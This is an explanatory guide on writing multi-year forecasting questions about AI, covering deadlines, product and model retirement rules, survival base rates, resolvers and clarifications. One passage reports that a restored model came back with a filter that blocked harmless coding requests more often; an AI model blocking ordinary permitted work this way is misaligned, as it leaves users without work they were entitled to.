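A company that supplies Larch with computing power needs the first answer, because it has to handle the busiest month. An investor who plans to sell shares at the end of 2029 needs the second. The last two matter to people who have to prepare by a certain time. For these, the writer has to choose between the month of the event and the date of the announcement. If Larch passed 50 million in December 2029 and its maker reported this in February 2030, a question about events before 2030 should resolve Yes, but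 a question about announcements before 2030 should resolve No.

Polymarket's ladder uses the "at any time" form. A model has to reach the score by December 31, so a record that lasts a day is enough. Yes is therefore at least as likely as it would be for a question about the score on December 31 itself. "By December 31" includes that day, which "before December 31" would exclude. With Metaculus' example wording, "before January 1, 2040", the last day that counts is clearly December 31, 2039.

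A question's form also affects when forecasting should close. If a source will publish a figure at a known time, Metaculus recommends closing the question just before then. If an event might happen at some point during a period, the question should stay open until shortly before the period ends. Metaculus used to suggest closing such questions a half to two-thirds of the way through, but dropped that advice when it changed its scoring. On a three-year question, the old advice would have prevented forecasters from using at least the last year of news.

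### "Never" and "after the range"

A question that asks for a date also needs separate options for the event happening after the last date in the range and for it never happening. An open upper bound combines the two. If forecasters put 40% of their probability beyond 2035, readers can't tell whether they expect a delay or think the event will never happen.

The median date can depend on whether forecasters assume the event will happen. Suppose they see a 60% chance that Larch ever reaches 50 million users: 30% by the end of 2029, another 20% by the end of 2034, and 10% later. Their median date is the end of 2034, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. If they assume Larch will reach 50 million, the median is the end of 2029, because half of the 60% falls by then. A reader who sees only "2034" might think that success would take eight years.

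Two questions are clearer than one: "Will Larch reach 50 million monthly users before January 1, 2036?" and "If it does, in which month?" The second is annulled if the answer to the first is No. To separate "later" from "never", the writer can also ask how likely Larch is to ever reach 50 million. Reaching it would settle that question, but a No might be impossible to confirm while Larch is still on sale, so the question suits an expert survey better than a scored forecast.

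### Long questions and slow feedback

How long a question runs should depend on the date of the decision, but forecasters find it hard to learn when they wait a long time for results. The Forecasting Research Institute published its check of the 2022 tournament about three years after the forecasts. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, only months after joining the LEAP panel, and found that later forecasts were more accurate.

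A question that resolves within a few months may not show how fast progress is. From a starting point of 27 hours, METR's horizon would reach about 86 hours in six months if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 49 hours if it doubled every seven. METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, ran from about half its estimate to more than twice it, so a result at six months could easily fit both trends. The difference would be much clearer after a year, when the horizon would be about 270 hours on the faster trend and 89 on the slower one. A writer with a 2029 deadline could therefore ask the same question about the end of each year, starting with 2027.

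A series of "at any time" questions can still give a false impression early on, because a question can resolve Yes within months but can't resolve No until the deadline. If someone opened a hundred such questions in 2027 and checked a year later, nearly all the resolved ones would be Yes, even if forecasters had been right to give most of the hundred a low chance.

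## What to do when the product or company disappears

Suppose you ask forecasters whether Sorrel, an invented AI tutoring app, will have at least 10 million monthly users in December 2029. In 2028 its maker closes it and moves the users to a new app. The literal answer is No, because a closed app has no users. But that answer would mislead a textbook publisher who wanted to know how many children would be learning from AI.

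If Sorrel closes, the writer can annul the question, resolve it No, pay half to each side, or apply the question to Sorrel's successor. Metaculus advises writers to state in the criteria what happens if an assumption fails. The choice affects forecasts from the first day, even if Sorrel never closes.

### What each rule asks forecasters to estimate

Let s be the chance that Sorrel is still running in December 2029, and p the chance that it has 10 million users if it is still running. Let q be the chance that Sorrel has a successor with 10 million users if it has closed.

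If a closure annuls the question, forecasters get a score only if Sorrel survives. That multiplies the expected score of every possible forecast by the same factor, s, so the honest forecast, p, still does best.

If a closure means No, a Yes requires Sorrel both to survive and to reach 10 million. The honest forecast is s × p.

If the two sides split the money after a closure, each Yes token pays 50 cents, and the fair price is sp + (1 − s)/2. Forecasting the same number gives the best expected Brier score on a platform that treats a closure as an outcome of 0.5.

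If the question follows the successor, Yes can happen in two ways, and the honest forecast is sp + (1 − s)q.

With s = 0.6, p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the same beliefs produce four different forecasts:

| If Sorrel closes | Honest forecast | Result | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annul | p | 70% | Sorrel's engineers, who need to know how many servers the app will need if it continues |
| Resolve No | sp | 42% | A school that would build its lessons around Sorrel |
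| Pay half | sp + (1 − s)/2 | 62% | Hardly anyone, except a market that has to divide the money |
| Follow the successor | sp + (1 − s)q | 58% | The textbook publisher |

Annulment lets forecasters ignore the maker's finances, and it is fair when nobody could have seen the closure coming. But in this example 40% of the work would go unscored, so forecasters have less reason to do it. Anyone with a bad forecast also has a reason to argue that a doubtful case is a closure.

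Resolving a question No when the product or company disappears rewards forecasters for finding out whether the company will last. But a reader who sees a forecast of 42% can't tell whether forecasters doubt the app's popularity or its maker's finances. On a real-money market, people holding No also gain if the company closes, which could matter if the company is small and some of them work there.

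Paying half pulls every forecast toward 50% and distorts forecasts of unlikely events the most. If Sorrel had a 2% chance of reaching 10 million users, a Yes token would still be worth 21 cents, nearly all of it from the chance of a closure. A market can avoid this by settling at the last price before the news, as Kalshi did after a death. If traders expect that price to be f, the fair price is f = sp + (1 − s)f, so f = p, the same as under annulment. But someone may manipulate the last price, or a leak may already have moved it.

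Following the successor keeps the question useful to people who care more about AI tutoring than about Sorrel. But forecasters then have to guess which app a resolver would accept as the successor, so this rule needs the most careful wording.

### Why an annulled question can look too optimistic

Under annulment, p is the chance of success among the futures in which Sorrel survives, and those are usually the futures in which it is doing better. Suppose Sorrel's maker is equally likely to be well funded or short of money. If it is well funded, Sorrel has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, an 80% chance of reaching 10 million users. If it is short of money, these chances are 30% and 40%. Overall, Sorrel then has a 60% chance of surviving, and p is 70%, the same figures used above.

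Suppose a group of schools considers paying to keep Sorrel running whatever happens. If they paid, Sorrel's chance of reaching 10 million would be 60%, the average of 80% and 40%. The 70% forecast would be too optimistic, because the schools' money would also save the weaker version of Sorrel.

Questions about whether a product will reach a target by a deadline have a similar problem. Suppose that each year Sorrel has a 20% chance of reaching its target, a 15% chance of closing first and a 65% chance of doing neither. Over three years it has a 41% chance of reaching the target, a 31% chance of closing first and a 27% chance of surviving without reaching it. If a closure annuls the question, the correct forecast is 0.41/(0.41 + 0.27), or about 60%. This is higher than 41% because the question can't resolve No until the deadline, and many products that would have missed the target close before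 then.

Metaculus warns against questions that can realistically end only as Yes or Annulled, because they are biased and create bad incentives. "Will Sorrel still be on sale in December 2029?" would have this problem if the question were annulled when Sorrel shut down.

### Estimating the chance of survival

If a product has a constant chance c of closing each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − c)ⁿ. With a 15% yearly chance of closing, its chance of survival is about 61% after three years and 44% after five. The three-year survival chance is 73% if the yearly chance of closing is 10%, and 34% if it is 30%.

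A writer can estimate c by dividing the number of closures in a group of similar products by the total number of years those products have run. The group has to include products that are still running. After Google announced in March 2013 that it would close its news reader, the Guardian published a list of 39 closed Google services and how long each had lasted. The writer Gwern pointed out that such a list can't show how long a product that is still running will last, because it leaves out every product that survived.

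Gwern's 2013 study, *Predicting Google closures*, covered 350 Google products. Google had closed, or announced it would close, 123 of them. The products had run for an average of 1,511 days each and about 1,450 years in total, a rate of 8.5 closures per 100 product-years. At that rate, about 77% of products would survive three years. A survival analysis, which counts a running product as having lasted at least until the study date, put the median life at 2,824 days, or 7.7 years. Closures were more common early in a product's life, so a writer should assume a higher rate for a new product.

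The study also used a Cox model, which estimates how much each feature of a product multiplies its risk of closure. Social products had nearly twice the risk of others. Products with few web search results were also at greater risk, but Gwern counted the results in 2013, after many of the products had closed, so the closures may have affected the counts. The effects of making money and of coming from an acquired company were too small to distinguish from chance.

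Gwern then published five-year forecasts for 15 products, both from the model and from personal judgment. By March 2018, 14 had survived and Project Glass had not. Google+ counted as a survivor, though Google announced the end of its public version seven months later. The model's probabilities implied about 11 survivors and Gwern's own about 12. The average Brier score was 0.083 for the model and 0.074 for Gwern, who knew, for example, that Google was unlikely to close Docs. The model gave Docs only a 63% chance of surviving. Fifteen mostly famous products are too few to show that judgment beats a model, but the results suggest adjusting a base rate for what is obvious about a product.

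Those figures describe one company's products before the chatbot era. The newer AI data cover model versions, which have much shorter lives. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examined 141 dated versions of text models and found a median service life of 16 months, using a method that includes versions still in service. The medians were 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports a median of 16.45 months for 22 retirements at three providers, with a range from 3.9 to 40.3 months. Like the Guardian's list, that sample counts only retirements, so its agreement with the larger study may be partly luck.

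If the median version lasts 16 months and versions close at a constant rate, about 21% would survive three years. The true figure is probably lower, because companies retire models on a schedule. Microsoft normally retires models on its cloud 18 months after launch. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put recent lifecycles at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24.

The choice of rule matters far more for a model version than for an established product. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4 as before, the honest forecasts are:

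| Rule | Survival 77% (Google products, to 2013) | Survival 21% (AI model versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Annul | 70% | 70% |
| Resolve No | 54% | 15% |
| Pay half | 65% | 54% |
| Follow the successor | 63% | 46% |

A three-year question about a single model version would probably be annulled under the first rule and be weak evidence of the model's quality under the second. This is another reason to name the service, such as ChatGPT, rather than the model behind it. No comparable survival data exists for AI services or the startups that sell them, so a writer has to use a rate from older software and check how much the forecast changes if that rate is doubled.

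Companies' published schedules are better evidence for short-term questions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the tentative retirement date for Claude Opus 4.6 as "not sooner than February 5, 2027". The model is therefore nearly certain to remain available until then, barring an emergency, but the date hardly helps with a question about 2029. OpenAI promises minimum notice periods in *Deprecations*, with an exception for safety and legal compliance.

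Closures also come in groups. According to *When the Model Retires*, OpenAI set one shutdown date, October 23, 2026, for six models, including GPT-4 and o1. Someone who had written a question about each model could have lost all six questions at once.

A version can also become irrelevant long before the company shuts it down. Zhang and colleagues tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models. When a company gave final notice of a version's retirement, typically 11 months after release, the version's share of revenue was 2.5% of its peak. If a question about such a version came due before the shutdown, the rules for closure would never apply, but few people would still care about the answer.

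### Renamed, merged, sold, suspended or closed

People describe all of these as a product "disappearing", but they call for different treatment:

| Event | Usual treatment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Continue with the new name | Someone gives the old name to a different product |
| Merger into another product | Follow the successor for questions about abilities; annul questions about user numbers | A small app passes any user threshold overnight because it joins a large one |
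| Sale | Continue, unless the question is about the seller | The title names the old owner |
| Suspension | Wait for a fixed period | The deadline falls during the suspension |
| Closure | Apply whichever of the four rules suits the reader | The product is closed in one place and open in another |

Even a careful researcher can find it hard to separate products that have died from those that someone else has continued. Google stopped supporting App Inventor, a tool for making phone apps, in December 2011, and MIT took it over half a year later. *Predicting Google closures* lists it in one passage among products that don't count as dead because someone else continued them, but in another gives December 2011 as the date of its death. The paper also counts products that Google had neglected for a decade as alive.

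The word "retired" is just as ambiguous for AI models. Anthropic distinguishes a deprecated model, which still works but has a retirement date, from a retired one. Yet it has kept Claude Opus 3 available to all paying chatbot subscribers since formally retiring it, and gives developers access on request. The retirement date can also depend on the seller. Anthropic ended its own service for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on February 19, 2026, but Ku and Siddiqui found later shutdown dates for both on Google Cloud. A question should therefore specify who must lose access to the product, and through which service, for it to count as closed.

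A model's name can stay in use after the model has been replaced. Databricks, a data company whose platform offers models from several AI companies, announced that from November 19, 2026 it would send requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A resolver who used the old name to run a test on December 1 would have been testing the new model, and might not have noticed.

Providers' lists of recommended replacements are a convenient basis for a successor clause because anyone can look them up. But a recommended replacement may behave quite differently from the original model. Groq, which runs models made by other companies, recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B as one replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui found that the two models disagreed on 19 of 50 test cases that each called for approval or refusal, and the replacement was stricter in 18 of those 19. The models ran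 with different settings, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a provider's recommendation doesn't by itself show that q is close to p.

A question that compares a new model with an old one may be impossible to resolve if the old model has been retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in papers and found that 41.6% were of models with a retirement date within two years of publication. If a forecasting question depends on running such a model again, the writer should have someone run the test and save the results while the model is still available.

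### A research team that never formed

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned. Three days later, Microsoft announced that the two would lead a new AI research team there. On November 21, RyanBeck (2023) opened the Metaculus question *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team" release*, about when that team would release a model or add a feature to an existing one. Forecasting was to continue until June 30, 2026.

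By the next day OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Metaculus annulled the question on November 29, eight days after it opened, almost certainly because there would be no such team.

The other rules would have worked badly. Because the question asked for a date, resolving it to the equivalent of No would have meant using a date beyond the end of the range. The best scores would have gone to people who guessed that Altman would return to OpenAI, which was a different question. OpenAI was the obvious successor, but it was already releasing features so often that the question would have resolved almost immediately. Paying half makes no sense when the answer is a date.

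Annulment was therefore the right result, and the writer could have included a clause such as "This question is annulled if the team has not started work by January 31, 2024." Waiting a week to open the question would also have helped, since a three-year question rarely needs to open the day after the news that prompted it.

### A prize that had stopped running

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest based on the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a person and a program and try to identify the program. A program that fooled half the judges would win a silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on September 24, 2021. The question's five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031 and put 0.5% of their probability after 2100.

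The contest had last taken place in 2019. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on October 27, 2021, about a month after it opened and before annulment was an option. If the end of the prize was the reason, Metaculus would now annul the question. The forecasts make sense as estimates of p, but readers should not have taken them to mean that anyone would award a medal in 2031.

Another Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. One of its four criteria is that the system can reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal. Because this criterion requires an equivalent test, not the medal itself, the question could still be resolved after the Loebner Prize ended.

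Naming the Loebner Prize in a question doesn't identify the test's format. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) explains that the traditional final had four judges, four programs and four humans, with 25 minutes of questioning in each of four rounds, while the 2019 contest had no judges at all. The post also couldn't establish how much the judges knew about the human participants, and such knowledge could make the test much harder to pass.

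Even a perfect program would sometimes fail the test by chance. If all four judges can only guess, the program has an 11 in 16 chance of fooling at least two of them, so it would fail 31% of the time. A question that requires a program to pass "reliably" has to state how many attempts it gets and how many it must win.

According to the post, a program can also reveal that it isn't human by knowing too much, such as the exact population of Norway, so its makers have to train or instruct it to act like an ordinary person. Without a prize, few companies have a reason to do that or to pay for judges. A functional test can outlive the institution that ran it, but the question then depends on whether anyone else will run it. A writer can describe the full procedure in the criteria and name someone who has agreed to run the test.

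### A model that came back

Claude Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, disappeared three days after their launch on June 9, 2026, but only temporarily. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence:

- June 12: The US government applies export controls that bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic can't check nationality in real time, so it suspends both for everyone.
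- June 26: The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations.
- June 30: The government lifts the controls.
- July 1: Anthropic restores access to Fable 5.

Polymarket's market on the return of Mythos 5, copied in Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026), resolved Yes. A Yes required only that one US partner regain access to a model named Claude Mythos 5 or one confirmed to be the same. The approval in June far exceeded that requirement, covering over 100 institutions according to a report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

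The market's price history starts on June 30, four days after that approval, so Polymarket apparently listed the July 17 date when the answer was already Yes. The title is also broader than the rule, since "US customers" suggests more than one partner. The description dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, two months too early. Whoever wrote it may have confused Mythos 5 with an earlier version, which would have mattered if Anthropic had restored only one of them.

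This market was about the suspension itself, so it didn't need a rule for closures, but other questions about the two models did. A test of Fable 5 planned for June 30, 2026 would have been impossible that day but possible the next, so there would have been no need to resolve the question No or annul it. A better rule is to run the test on the first day the product returns, if that is within 90 days, and otherwise to treat the product as closed. The 90 days are arbitrary, but without a limit the question could stay open forever.

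A product may also return in a different form. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to an older model. Its score on a coding test could have fallen even though the underlying model was the same. The criteria should state whether the resolver tests the product as customers receive it, since that is usually the version readers care about. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement with the government as a fragile truce, so anyone writing a question that July also had to allow for another suspension.

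### How finance handles the same problem

Financial contracts often outlast the companies and interest rates they refer to, and their rules mostly switch the contract to the successor. When one US company buys another with its own shares, the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees US stock options, normally adjusts existing options to cover whatever shareholders received. If the buyer gave half a share for each old share, an option on 100 old shares becomes an option on 50 of the buyer's shares, for the same total price. If shareholders received only cash, the option becomes a claim on a fixed amount of cash.

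Replacing LIBOR, an interest rate that banks used in contracts worth trillions of dollars, required a conversion as well as a successor rate. In 2020, the derivatives industry's association, ISDA, published standard fallbacks for contracts that would still be running when LIBOR ended. Dollar contracts moved to SOFR, a rate based on overnight loans backed by US government debt. Because SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR, the fallbacks added a fixed amount based on the median gap over five years, about 0.26 percentage points for the three-month rate. The fallbacks also applied if the regulator declared that LIBOR no longer represented its market, even if someone was still publishing it.

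Forecasting questions can copy the public trigger and the fixed conversion, but the conversion is harder for AI products. A merger agreement states what each old share is worth, but no comparable document states how many of a merged app's users would have stayed with the old app. If the company stops reporting the old app's users separately, it is better to annul a question about user numbers than to have the resolver invent a conversion rate.

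## Who settles the question, and how rules are changed while it is open

Even good criteria leave some decisions to the resolver. If Sorrel's maker closes the app and launches two replacements, the resolver has to decide which, if either, is the successor. Resolvers differ most in how they handle cases like this, where the criteria don't fit what happened. On a three-year question, the resolver may also be someone who hasn't started the job when the question is written.

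### Staff, expert councils and token holders

Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Question Writing* bars question authors from keeping that power for themselves or giving it to other users. Administrators follow the question's text whenever they can, and may cancel the question if events don't clearly fit it.

Some questions need an expert's opinion because no publication could settle them. Metaculus can appoint a resolution council for these, made up of one or more people with relevant knowledge, if the criteria provide for one. Parallel, the company behind the AI Forecasting Dictionary, launched a similar service in 2019 for any forecasting project. Its AI Forecasting Resolution Council consisted of volunteers with technical expertise in AI.

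One of Parallel's examples shows why a council can be useful. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that by 2020 an AI could learn to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level just by playing against itself. The methods very plausibly existed by 2020, but if nobody had built the program, the literal answer would be No. A council could instead judge whether someone could have built it with the technology and resources of 2020. It could also compare scores on two versions of a benchmark, which would help when the benchmark changes.

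Like *AI safety forecasting questions*, *Long list of AI questions* relies on a council to resolve many of its questions. It adds the condition that the council must be willing to do the work. If a question refers to "a resolution council" but nobody has agreed to serve on one, the question has no resolver.

Polymarket leaves most disputed cases to a vote. A proposer puts down a deposit and states the outcome, and others can challenge it with deposits of their own. If the dispute continues, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the answer. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past rulings, says voters look for what a reasonable participant would have understood when the market opened. When the company MicroStrategy renamed itself Strategy, voters treated the two names as one company. By the same standard, a hot dog probably wouldn't count in a market on whether someone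 ate a sandwich, even if it met some dictionary's definition.

A question writer can therefore expect UMA voters to accept a simple change of product name. This approach may also explain why traders were so sure that the June 15 market on Claude Mythos would resolve Yes, even though a strict reader could have ruled No.

Voters don't always apply the approach consistently. In 2025, the rules for markets on the Detroit Grand Prix and New York's Democratic mayoral primary both allowed resolution by a consensus of credible reporting. Voters accepted that for the primary but insisted on official confirmation for the Grand Prix. Timing can also matter, because a proposal that was sound when someone made it can stand even if contrary evidence appears later. If nobody has made a proposal by then, voters have to weigh the new evidence. Polymarket Guide also reports that a small group had disproportionate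 influence over rulings until July 2025, when Polymarket publicly called for wider participation. Past rulings may therefore tell a forecaster little about how a different group will vote in 2029.

### A judge chosen late: the cultured-meat bet

In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made a bet about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. Dickens put up $2,000 against Shlegeris's $2,800. Dickens would win if, by the end of 2021, a restaurant regularly sold an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. The terms didn't define "regularly", "sells" or "restaurant".

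On December 19, 2020, a private members' club in Singapore sold chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat, for about $17. The Metaculus question *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017) resolved Yes the same day. The word "regularly" made the bet harder to settle. According to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, the club later offered the nuggets only as takeout and claimed to have just ten portions a week. A volunteer tried to order them twice and failed both times. By October 2021 the club had stopped offering them because of production delays.

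The two sides eventually found an arbiter, who defined "regularly" as at least three meals a week for four weeks in a row before the end of 2021. The arbiter ruled for Dickens. Other definitions would have been just as reasonable:

| Possible reading | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Three meals a week for four straight weeks, at any time before 2022 | Yes, according to the arbiter |
| Still on sale at the end of 2021 | Doubtful, because the club had stopped by October |
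| On sale to any member of the public | Doubtful, because it was a private club |
| Served regularly, even if free | Easier to satisfy, because a test kitchen in Israel was giving away cultured chicken |

Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, reports that the judge remained unsure about the ruling even after making it. That doubt is understandable, because a judge who defines a term late, already knowing roughly what restaurants are serving, can decide the winner by choosing a number. The same definition would have been uncontroversial in 2016. The bet on image generators was in a better position because its terms named Gwern as judge from the start.

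### The letter of a question or its intent

A question can also be clearly worded and still resolve to the wrong answer. Gil calls such questions misaligned, as opposed to ambiguous, and gives the example of a contract on the Tradesports exchange about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The contract required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched a missile, but the department considered the details a matter of national security and would not confirm them, so the contract resolved No.

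Gil points out that the harm done by a misaligned question depends on whether forecasters see the problem coming. The traders apparently didn't expect the department to stay silent, so their prices were a useful forecast of a launch, but those who correctly predicted one lost money. If they had expected the silence, their prices would have reflected it. They would have kept their money, but anyone using the price to judge the risk of a launch would have been misled.

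The best argument for resolving a question strictly by its text is that the text is the only thing all forecasters share. If the resolver may depart from it, they have to forecast the resolver's opinion, and knowing the subject helps them less. A forecaster who knows exactly what an AI company will do, but sees a 70% chance that the resolver will call it a Yes, can expect at most about 12 points on Metaculus' Baseline score, which measures forecasts against chance. A forecaster who was also sure of the ruling could get nearly 100. A flexible resolver is more dangerous when money is at stake, because anyone who can influence the ruling can profit from it.

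The best argument for following intent is that people ask questions to learn about the world, and nobody can foresee every way three years of events might break a rule. A strict resolver can reward people for noticing a loophole instead of understanding AI. Gil therefore thinks some ambiguity can be useful when a writer can't find wording that captures what matters, provided forecasters trust the arbiter. The argument for following intent gets stronger the longer a question runs.

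For a multi-year question, the resolver should follow the text wherever it has only one reasonable reading, and use the writer's intent to choose between readings or fill gaps. Overriding clear text would penalize the people who read it most carefully. Because the writer may not be around to ask in 2029, the criteria should state the question's purpose, for example "This question is meant to measure how many people learn from the company's AI tutor, whatever its name." A sentence like that would have settled the MicroStrategy case. It wouldn't have helped with the missile contract, whose wording was clear but which needed a fallback source, such as confirmation by the South Korean or Japanese government.

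### When a clarification is fair

A clarification, made while a question is open, explains how the existing rules apply to a particular case. It is fair if the text already allowed that reading and nobody yet knows which side it will help. The writer should notify everyone who has made a forecast so they can update it.

Suppose a question on Sorrel's users doesn't specify whether accounts that schools create for their pupils count. If the writer rules in 2027 that they count, when Sorrel has few such accounts, forecasters can adjust and have little to complain about. If the writer makes the same ruling in January 2030, when Sorrel has 9 million ordinary users and 3 million pupils, the ruling decides the question.

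Even a fair clarification affects people who have already forecast. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. If a clarification comes 30 months into a 36-month question, a forecaster who has taken part from the start and updates immediately will get five-sixths of the score from forecasts made under the old wording. On a market, the price moves as soon as traders read the clarification, and some of them gain or lose money that day. Writers should therefore answer hypothetical questions early, while the answers still seem unimportant. The writer of the Manifold market on ChatGPT could have ruled on robots months before the last two weeks.

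A change that contradicts the text is an amendment, even if the writer calls it a clarification. Gil sets out the main options:

- Edit the question. This is acceptable if few people have forecast and little is at stake.
- Reserve the right to change the rules at any time, as the crypto exchange FTX did. This suits the platform, but forecasters have to trust it completely.
- Annul the old question and open a corrected one. This makes sense if the old wording was incoherent, but it throws away everyone's work.
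- Keep both open. Nobody loses a score, but two similar questions divide forecasters' attention and may confuse readers.
- Close the old question to new forecasts, score it under its original rules, and open a corrected version.

For a long-running question, closing the old version is usually the fairest choice, because forecasters get the scores they earned under the rules they accepted.

Finding flaws before a question opens is better still. In 2021 Polymarket was paying bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who spotted them. Augur, another crypto platform, let traders buy a contract that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. Others could take a high price as a sign that the wording was weak, and buy the contract as protection if they forecast anyway. But in an earlier version of Augur, scammers made money by creating invalid questions on purpose. Metaculus could ask a second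 question about whether the first will resolve as Ambiguous, though Gil notes that this might double the number of questions on the site.

### Settling a question by later opinion

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel are supposed to settle one of their own forecasting questions in December 2030. The question describes three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked panelists what percentage of LEAP members would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened by then. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

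The institute's report at first presented a prediction of how a panel would vote as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, following up a criticism by Yarrow Bouchard, explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* why the figure was not the probability of that scenario. A prediction of how a panel will vote depends on both what happens and how well the panel judges it.

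A panelist may believe that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. For this panelist, the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

The survey didn't ask for that chance either. It asked for a share of panelists. Suppose the same person expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 15% if it isn't. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 15%, or 31%. If it used the absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 15%. One belief about AI can therefore produce several correct answers:

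| What the question asks for | Best answer |
|---|---|
| The chance of rapid progress | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice | 36% |
| The share of panelists choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 31% |
| The share of panelists choosing "rapid", scored by absolute error | 15% |

Most panelists probably did not work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what panelists were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted he had misread it. The 23% figure is therefore hard to interpret even when labeled correctly, because some panelists probably gave their own probability and others predicted the vote.

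The institute changed the wording in three places. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also defended the design, saying it wanted a question it could score even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, argued that asking about the panel helps separate a stubborn person's own view from the view of the experts as a group. titotal replied that one number can't do this, because someone who expects an accurate panel and sees a 50% chance of rapid progress might give the same answer as someone who expects the panel to vote at random.

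Karger also objected that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this but pointed out that only a few of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, so readers were likely to quote this question.

titotal's solution is to ask panelists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and perhaps for the share of the panel that would agree with them. Their own probabilities show what they believe, and the institute can score their predictions about the panel. This takes more of the panelists' time but is much easier to interpret.

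Bouchard thought that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress still had to choose "slow", because they were asked only for the best match of the three scenarios. Progress far beyond the rapid scenario would likewise count as "rapid". A question that has to last five years should include "slower than any of these" and "faster than any of these" as options.

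The panel may also disband before it can resolve the question. The institute has planned LEAP's monthly surveys through 2028, so it would have to continue the panel or reassemble it two years later. If only the most enthusiastic members came back, their votes might differ from those of the panel that people were asked to predict.

### AI systems as resolvers

An AI system can resolve far more questions than a panel can. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, AI agents both wrote and resolved the questions. Agents with web access turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions with resolution criteria. Other agents then rated each draft on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only drafts with the top rating on all three passed. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the drafts.

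They estimate that about 96% of these questions were verifiable and unambiguous, based on an expert's finding that 3 of a random 100 needed annulling. Outside forecasters who rated a separate sample rejected about 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, although some questions with flawed wording may still resolve without trouble.

Three copies of a Google Gemini 3 Pro agent, one with a different prompt, resolved the questions. If they disagreed, an Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 agent decided the answer. The expert found four errors in the sample of 100, and the researchers estimated the system's accuracy at about 95%. This is a good result, especially for models that are now a year old, because always answering No would have been right about 71% of the time.

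The errors are more worrying for long questions. Two of the four were failures to annul, and the system caught only one of the three questions that needed annulling. It annulled five of the 1,499 questions overall, and Opus made the decision each time. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to rely on search-result snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Three cases are too few for a reliable rate. But if 20% of three-year questions needed annulling and a resolver missed two-thirds of those, it would get about 13% of all three-year questions wrong for this reason alone.

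The wording of the prompt also affected how the agents resolved questions. The two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent on at least 100. Naming a model without its prompt therefore doesn't fully specify the resolver. The search tools and other software around the model probably matter too.

Ozzie Gooen, a researcher who builds forecasting tools, suggested in *My current claims and cruxes on LLM forecasting* (2024) that standardized AI systems usable on any platform might settle subjective questions. Gooen returned to the subject in January 2025 with *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions: An Early Exploration*. A standard system would be especially useful for questions that now need a council, since a writer could test it on examples before opening the question.

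### Fixing the AI in the contract

In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes choosing the AI judge when the contract is written and never changing it. The contract would specify the exact model version, prompt and sources, and record them on a blockchain so that nobody could quietly alter them. Traders could inspect all this before betting. Hall thinks the model need not be perfect as long as its behavior is predictable. He advises technology companies and a16z crypto is part of a venture capital firm, so both have an interest in the industry.

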